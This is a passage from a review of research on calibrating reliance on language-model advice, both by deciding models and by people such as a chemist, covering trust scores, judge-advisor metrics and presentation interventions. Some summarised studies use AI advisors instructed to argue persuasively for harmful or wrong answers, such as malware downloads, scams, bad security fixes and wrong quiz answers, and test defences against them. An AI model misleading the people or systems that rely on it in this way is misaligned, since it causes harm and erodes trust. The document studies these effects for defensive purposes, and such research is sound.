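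If poor estimates caused most of the errors, giving the models the correct probabilities should fix them. Chu and Huang tried this on 24 of the scenarios, adding the exact probability of each possible state of the partner to every prompt. Across the seven models, they could compare 396 decisions where the history was the same and both answers were valid. Adding the probabilities corrected 18 decisions and introduced 10 new errors. Haiku accounted for six of the corrections and five of the new errors. Each scenario ran only once per condition, so chance may explain some changes in both directions. Qwen seemed to improve most, from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but six of its eight corrected decisions replaced invalid answers.

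A trust score gives a deciding model less information than this, since it is a rough estimate and does not include the costs. The benchmark is also easier than a real search because its prompts explain exactly how the partner behaves. Sol's result shows that a strong model can make these decisions almost perfectly when it has the full rules, but not how well it would judge an advisor from ten noisy experiments.

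### Keeping the advice away from the deciding model

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) studied advisors that deliberately mislead. Six models worked on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that included real malware (4 tasks), picking the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam (10 tasks), and choosing which of four code changes fixed a security flaw (10 tasks). The advisor, GPT-5, had the right answer and argued either for or against it.

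Without advice, the models succeeded 71.2% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91.1%, and harmful advice lowered it to 30.6%. When asked, the models could often tell the two kinds apart, but they did not use this judgement when they read the advice and acted on it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions that the harmful advisor recommended −0.47 on average, and those that the helpful advisor recommended 0.54.

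Robinson and colleagues therefore built a "vigilance harness", a program that splits the decision into three separate calls to the model. One call reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends. Another estimates the value v of that action, between −1 and 1, without seeing the advisor's arguments. The third chooses an action with no knowledge of the advice. The program also keeps an estimate λ of how helpful the advisor is, which it updates in two steps:

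P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ).

Bayes' rule gives P, the probability that the advisor is helpful, and λ moves part of the way towards P. The program then compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone, and takes the advised action if λ is higher.

Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and the model gives the first suggestion a value of 0.8. P is then 0.9 and λ rises to 0.66. If τ is 0.71, the model still follows its own choice. It would have to give the suggestion a value of about 0.92 or more to follow the advisor straight away. If the value is −0.8 instead, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.34.

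The table compares the harness with reading the advice directly and with a one-line warning in the prompt that the advice may be manipulative.

| How the model uses advice | Success with harmful advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it directly | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Reads it with a warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Gets no advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |

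Compared with reading advice directly, the harness gained 36.4 percentage points under harmful advice and lost 17.2 under helpful advice. It protects the model well, but mostly by restoring the performance the model could reach alone. On these averages, reading advice directly works best if fewer than about a third of advisors are harmful, and ignoring all advice works best if more than about 39% are. The harness works best only between those points, and its lead there is less than half a percentage point.

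The harness's caution depends on τ. With τ set to 0.5 for every model, success was 75.6% with helpful advice and 53.1% with harmful advice. With τ at 0.2, harmful advice reduced success to 1.4%. The harness might do better over a long series of decisions with one good advisor, because λ would have time to rise.

λ resembles BORA's trust score, but it records only the model's own opinion of the advice, because the harness never checks whether an action worked. This is useful where the first mistake may install a virus, since the harness can reject bad advice before anyone acts on it. But it fails where the model judges advice poorly. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning worked better than the harness. An optimiser has better evidence because it can measure each result.

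### Learning which advisor is reliable

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether models use a record of past answers. They trained small models by rewarding correct final answers. Two peers advised each model, one always right and the other always wrong, and the prompt included the peers' answers to five earlier questions. At test time, the researchers swapped the peers' roles for the current question only. A model that relied on the record would follow the peer that was now wrong and lose accuracy.

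This mostly did not happen. When one Qwen model could see the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding. It judged the current arguments and largely ignored the history. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on coding, so it did not judge the arguments very well.

Epistemic Context Learning forces the model to use the history by splitting the task in two. The model first sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer is. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers and its own summary, but not the history. During training, one version also gets a reward of 1 for naming the most reliable peer in the first stage.

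Splitting the task matters as much as the reward. On mathematics, when the model was given only its peers' final answers, ordinary training gave 73.0% accuracy. Splitting the task raised accuracy to 75.7%, and also rewarding the model for naming the right peer raised it to 81.1%. When Zhou and colleagues added the same reward without splitting the task, accuracy fell to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current question.

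In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. Models named the right peer 82% to 100% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, three larger models named the right peer 85% to 92.5% of the time without special training. Two small models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

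The sample history that Zhou and colleagues publish doesn't mark past answers as right or wrong, so a model that cannot answer the earlier questions itself will struggle to tell who answered them correctly. This probably explains some of the small models' difficulty on GPQA. A chemist's deciding model would not have this problem because its record contains measured results.

Training helped most where a model's initial accuracy was low. On MMLU-Pro with deceptive peers, it raised Qwen 3-8B's accuracy from 70.0% to 83.3%, but Qwen 3-4B's fell from 84.4% to 82.2%. The test sets contained only 90 and 40 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

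Following the record more closely lowers accuracy when the record stops being a good guide. Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with the two-stage method, so that the trusted peer was suddenly wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7%, far below the 85.6% it achieved with no peers. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, apparently because it still checked the trusted peer's answer. GPT-5-mini's behaviour is much safer for an optimiser whose advisor tends to get worse during a search. The optimiser would also have to replace a summary written at the start as new results arrived.

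### Showing the score or enforcing it

A builder can put the trust score in the deciding model's prompt and let the model decide how to use it, or have a separate program use the score to limit what the model can do. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the second approach. Its program estimates the probability that each advisor's answer is correct, using Bayesian updating on answers that someone has verified. The program then changes the deciding model's internal calculations so that the model gives less attention to less reliable advisors.

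The program also decides whether the model should see any advice. Let T be the estimated reliability of the best advisor, κ the model's estimated accuracy alone, ρ its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses to bad advice. When ρ exceeds κ and δ is positive, the program allows advice only if

T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ).

If κ is 0.6, ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.2, advice is worth using once T reaches 0.4. For a stronger model with a κ of 0.8, T must reach 0.67. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports including the model's own ability in the rule. It tested nine models and found that no rule based only on the source's reliability was best for any of them, since evidence that helps a weak model can make a strong one less accurate.

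Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advice with convincing wrong answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on the harder group of tasks.

| Share of advice replaced | No advice | Reads all advice | BaRe-Mem | Questions where BaRe-Mem used advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

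Changing the attention without the option to refuse all advice eventually reduced accuracy below that of the model alone, because ranking the advisors does not show whether even the best one is worth using. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely give. It needs verified answers too. About 170 of these brought clear gains, but a search with ten interventions will never produce that many.

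The chemist can control reliance more simply by having a program calculate the trust score from measured results and limit how many of the next tests can use the advisor's suggestions. The deciding model chooses which suggestions to test within that limit, so it can still apply its knowledge of chemistry, but a persuasive argument cannot raise the limit. When the limit is zero, the program should leave the suggestions out of the prompt, since showing a low score beside them may have little effect. The limit must still allow for the minimum rate of trials.

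Showing the score is more reasonable when the deciding model is strong, mistakes do little harm and the prompt also gives the costs of each action. A builder can test in advance whether showing the score works by presenting the same decision many times with a score of 0.2 and many times with 0.9, with everything else unchanged. This test needs model calls but no experiments. If the model accepts nearly as many suggestions at 0.2 as at 0.9, the builder has to enforce the score outside the prompt. If the model's choices do change, the builder still needs to compare them with the best choices on simulated problems, because Gemini and Sonnet also changed their choices at the right times and still paid for too much protection.

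## When a person decides how much to rely

Many chemists read a language model's suggestions themselves and choose which ones to test. A trust score can only inform their choice unless a program also limits it. Psychologists have long studied such decisions with the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers who study AI advice have adopted this framework, with the AI as the advisor.

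### Over-reliance, under-reliance and weight of advice

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Researchers usually count only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, because accepting advice they already agreed with shows little about reliance.

Suppose three chemists each disagree with an advisor on ten yes-or-no questions, and the advisor is right on six of them.

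| Chemist | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 60% | 17% | 25% | 8 |
| Ben | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 60% | 50% | 75% | 4 |
| Carla | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6 |

Anna and Ben accept the same amount of advice, but Anna ends up with twice as many correct answers because she is better at telling good advice from bad. The sum of the two error rates measures this ability. It is exactly 100% for anyone who, like Carla, accepts right and wrong advice equally often, whatever their acceptance rate. Anna's sum is 42%, while Ben's is 125%, which is worse than choosing at random. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, likewise defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect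 and act on the difference.

A rise in acceptance can therefore look like progress even when people have become no better at judging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with an explanation for each. Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so the figures cover all listings.

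| What participants saw | Advice followed | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Sum of the two | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 64.9% | 32.2% | 56.2% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 74.1% | 22.6% | 64.6% | 87.2% | 66.9% |

The sum hardly changed. People followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and made more correct decisions because it was usually right. If it had been right on only 25% of the listings and people had behaved the same way, the richer display would have lowered their accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

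For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a chemist expects a mixture to produce 10 micromoles of hydrogen an hour and the advisor predicts 20.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Error if the true value is 18 | Error if the true value is 8 |
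|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The weight doesn't show whether the chemist was right to move toward the advisor's estimate, but a track record can help. If the chemist's and advisor's errors are independent and average zero, the best weight on the advisor's estimate is the variance of the chemist's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. With typical errors of 4 for the chemist and 2 for the advisor, that is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8.

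The average weight people give to advice can be misleading too. In an experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), people guessed the number of beans in a jar and revised their guesses after reading advice from GPT-4o. Most either adopted the advice almost completely or ignored it, so an average weight of 0.5 would have described few of them.

### How trust follows a record

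Older experiments mostly found that people give advice too little weight. *Seeking advice* calls this the most consistent finding on how people revise their judgements, even though people would usually do better to average their own estimate with someone else's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found the same discounting in a series of studies. They also found that advisors gain a reputation quickly and that people revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

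The advisors in that tradition were mostly human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied statistical models instead, in five studies with 2,367 participants. In one study, people predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw the results of 15 forecasts made by a model, by themselves or by both. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

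This result does not mean that people generally avoid algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and note that others often cite the 2015 paper for a broader claim than it makes. The two findings are consistent if people start with high expectations of a machine and lower them when they see it fail.

Recent work with language models supports that account. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student about a question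 the student had felt unsure of. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another. The table gives the share of students who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Model's first four answers | Correct answers revealed | Correct answers not revealed |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

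Students who learned the correct answers took the model's record into account, but far from fully. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they had been, so a model that had been wrong four times in a row was still persuasive. Students who didn't learn the correct answers followed the model just as often whatever its record, although they rated the one that was always wrong as making mistakes somewhat more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

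Because the two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third that randomly assigned which students learned the correct answers. This time, the student had answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had learned the correct answers and talked with the model, 67% gave in if it had been right four times and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Among those who had not learned the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

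This experiment also shows that an advisor's good record can lead people to make mistakes. The students with the reliable advisor had good reason to trust it, but that trust made them three times as likely to abandon a correct answer.

### How people differ from a three-score average

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, people's reliance behaves in some ways like BORA's three-score average. Both start high, the average at 0.9. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, with GPT-5 and human advisors, people who disagreed with the advisor in the first conversation gave in to the model 83% of the time and to a human 50% of the time, before either had a track record. Both also stay about the same without feedback. BORA's score doesn't change when no results arrive, and in the first experiment that withheld the correct answers, the students' reliance showed no systematic change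 over the first four conversations.

The high starting point also partly explains why trust appears to fall more than it rises. From 0.9, one wrong answer lowers the average to 0.45, while one right answer raises it only to 0.95. The rule treats successes and failures alike, but a score near the top has little room to rise. In the fourth experiment, the model's success rate went from 83% in the first conversation to 90% after a perfect record, but the change was not statistically significant. An exploratory comparison that better matched the share of true answers did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in a model rather than build it.

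None of these four experiments can show whether trust falls faster than it recovers, because none had an advisor that got worse and then better. Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding suggests that a person's trust would recover more slowly than BORA's score, which returns to 1 after three successes in a row, however many failures came before.

People's reliance also falls less than the average does. Four wrong answers would take the average to 0, yet 61% of the unsure students and 21% of the confident ones still accepted the advice. The students' own confidence clearly mattered as well as the advisor's record. In all four experiments, people who were surer of their first answer were harder to persuade.

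People may also use a different standard from BORA's. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which people's trust tended to grow with experience if a system was right at least 70% of the time, and to shrink otherwise. With an advisor that is right 70% of the time, BORA's score would on average fall from 0.9 to 0.7, while those people's trust would rise.

The effect of an advisor's record also depended on whether the advisor was a model or a human. In the fourth experiment, the model's success rate in the last conversation was 55% when its earlier advice had been half right and 90% when it had all been right. For human advisors, the rate rose only from 45% to 51%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently, or that human advisors explained even correct answers badly. The model's messages were about four times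 as long as the human advisors' messages.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with a short average. In its experiments, people rated their trust in an AI assistant from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to predict these ratings from the record, using 900 interactions from 30 people. The assistant's accuracy over its last five answers had a correlation of only 0.345 with stated trust, so it explained about 12% of the variation. An exponential average reached 0.434 and a trained regression model 0.509, but all three were poor at detecting very high or very low trust. The experiments did not test a three-score average, which would probably do no better than the average of five. A program that needs to know how much a chemist trusts the advisor should therefore ask the chemist.

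### Whether people with advice beat the better of the two alone

A person who accepts only good advice should do better than either the person or the advisor alone, but this seldom happens. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also cite one in which AI assistance improved people's performance and explanations added no further improvement. The results are compatible because advice can help people without bringing them up to the advisor's level.

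In the used-car experiment, which is typical, participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice, but even the best group reached only 66.9%. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting advice improves accuracy only if the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. Participants rejected it on 30.5% of listings, and it was wrong on only about a third of those.

In a second task from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They got 36% right alone and 46% right with advice that was designed to be correct half the time. They would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the advice had it, but they couldn't tell which to trust. A chemist who overrules a good advisor should occasionally check whether the suggestions she rejected would have worked.

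Following only part of the advice can be worse than following none. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, illustrate this with a task in two steps. A safe first move earns 0.5. A risky first move earns 1 if the right second move follows and loses 1 otherwise. Left alone, an inexperienced user plays safe and earns 0.5. An advisor that knows the best plan recommends the risky move and then the right second one. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability α, and otherwise plays safe at the first step or guesses at the second, the average reward is

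(1 − α)/2 + α².

At α = 0.3 this is 0.44, less than the user would have earned alone. The advice helps only if the user accepts it more than half the time. A trust score based on the results would fall, even though every suggestion was right. Dieckow and Murena propose that the advisor estimate how often the user accepts suggestions and plan accordingly. In their simulations this approach worked much better for users who rarely accepted advice, but they have not tested it with people. A chemist who receives a plan of several linked experiments should therefore commit to all of it or none of it, and score it as one intervention.

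### Changing how people use advice

Bo and colleagues tested three ways of presenting advice, with 400 participants who each answered two LSAT questions and two bean-counting questions. One group saw a disclaimer after the advice, reminding them to verify it. Another saw the advice with the model's low-probability words highlighted. A third group got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The rest saw the plain advice.

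In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice. In the bean task, a person counts as accepting advice if they moved their guess towards it at all, and advice counts as wrong if it was no closer to the truth than the person's own guess.

| Presentation | LSAT under-reliance | LSAT over-reliance | Beans under-reliance | Beans over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 34% | 56% | 9% | 85% |
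| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 9% | 78% |
| Highlighted words | 48% | 38%* | 7% | 77% |
| Answer left out | 42% | 37%* | 33%* | 57%* |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer made people more cautious, which helped them avoid some bad advice but also seemed to make them miss some good advice. On the LSAT, highlighting lowered the sum of the two errors only from 90% to 86%. The disclaimer lowered it to 73%, and it was the only change that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice (p = 0.04). That result could plausibly be luck, because it was one of twelve such comparisons, counting three definitions of acceptance for the beans. A fixed disclaimer may also lose its effect once people have seen it many times, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge.

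They also found that people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had relied on advice correctly. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after people had wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected advice than after they had made the right choice. A rule that lets a chemist overrule the trust score whenever she feels sure could therefore allow many of the worst decisions.

Srinivasan and Thomason instead adapted the advice to the user's current trust. In their first experiments, a simulated assistant advised members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Trust strongly affected whether people accepted the advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

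When a user's trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons the answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance, the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance, and both worked better than always giving the same kind of explanation. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate overall. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" when trust was low had little effect.

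They then repeated the test on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The figures cover cases where the user's first answer differed from the model's.

| Measure | Ordinary advice | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both errors, low and high trust combined | 83.5% | 68.2% |
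| Correct final decisions, low and high trust combined | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The drop in the sum from 83.5% to 68.2% is more informative than either separate improvement, because it suggests that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Pushing distrustful users to accept more advice and trusting users to accept less would reduce the first two figures even if nobody judged the advice any better. The size of the effect is uncertain, since each group had only 30 people and no significance test is reported alongside these figures.

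Part of the benefit may come from how the system produced the counter-arguments. The model answered each question ten times and gave the majority answer as its advice. If any of the ten attempts had reached the other answer, the system used the reasoning from one of them as the counter-argument. Users therefore saw counter-arguments only when the model's answers differed, which is also when it was more likely to be wrong. A chemist's program could do something similar by asking the model for each suggestion several times and showing her the best case against it when the answers differ.

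The method also assumes that very high or very low trust is a problem in itself. But high trust in an excellent advisor is reasonable, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems could check whether trust matches the advisor's ability.

### Showing people a trust score

The simplest way to use a trust score is to display it, and there is some evidence that this helps when people's expectations are wrong. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with the help of AI advisors of low, medium or high quality. They overestimated the accuracy of the low- and medium-quality advisors, and relied on them less once they saw the true accuracy. Their expectations of the high-quality advisor were about right, and seeing its true accuracy didn't change how much they relied on it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes earlier work which found that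 a system's stated and observed accuracy affected trust much more than the confidence it displayed.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested something closer to a displayed track record, with less encouraging results. One group saw a visualisation of past performance and became slightly, though not significantly, worse at matching their reliance to the AI's correctness. The researchers think the display probably led people to rely on the AI more even when it was wrong. In another group, the AI asked users questions, which significantly improved how well their reliance matched its correctness.

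One reason a displayed score may fail is that a single average hides which questions the advisor is good at. Suppose the advisor is right about dyes 90% of the time and about surfactants 30% of the time, while the chemist is right 60% of the time on both. If she asks about each equally often, the displayed score is 60%, so the advice looks no better than her own judgement. If she followed it on dyes and ignored it on surfactants, she would be right 75% of the time. The LSAT experiment had the same problem, because an accurate label of 50% would not have helped anyone tell which suggestions were right.

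An overall record can be enough, however, when an advisor's quality varies little between questions. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students got only an answer, with no argument. Among those who learned the correct answers afterwards, 25% accepted the last piece of wrong advice from a source that had always been right, compared with 6% from one that had always been wrong. Splitting the record also leaves less data for each part. If an advisor succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error is 15 percentage points with ten interventions and 22 with five. The chemist can split her record into at most two broad types of suggestion, and should see the number of cases beside each score.

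A score also depends on outcomes, which often arrive late or never. The result of career or financial advice may take years, and many other things will have influenced it. Jones and colleagues' students show what happens without feedback, but people can sometimes judge advice without it. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, where advisors estimated the dates of historical events, people could distinguish good advisors from bad ones without learning the answers, perhaps because some estimates were obviously implausible. People can judge advice without outcomes mainly on subjects they already know. Across the four experiments with language models, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true claim was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one to people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive to those who were 50% confident.

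The chemist is better off, since most of her experiments give a clear result within days. But she gets results only for the suggestions she tests. If she tests only those that look plausible to her, the score reflects her judgment as well as the advisor's, and it is weak evidence about the suggestions she rejects. Occasionally testing a rejected suggestion, chosen at random, would show whether her judgment helps.

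Finally, people may follow the number instead of judging the case. In the used-car experiment, the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed. Showing people that the two verdicts agreed still made them follow the advice more, while showing them that the verdicts disagreed did not change their decisions. A high trust score could have the same effect. The students gave up correct answers after four good conversations, which suggests that it would.

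Following the number is sometimes the best policy, though. The car buyers would have done better by accepting every verdict than by judging each one themselves. Whether a person should follow the number depends on whether they have useful information that the advisor lacks. If the chemist's rejections are right less than half the time, she should follow the advisor more. If they are usually right, a prominent score could make her decisions worse.

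A display for the chemist should therefore show her own record beside the advisor's, and appear only after she has written down her own prediction. Bo and colleagues note that answering first already encourages people to think for themselves. The program could also have her rate her trust in the advisor, and intervene only when her rating is far from the advisor's measured record. If she rates her trust at 9 out of 10 when only three of the last ten suggestions helped, the program could show her the case against the next suggestion and make her wait ten seconds before accepting it.
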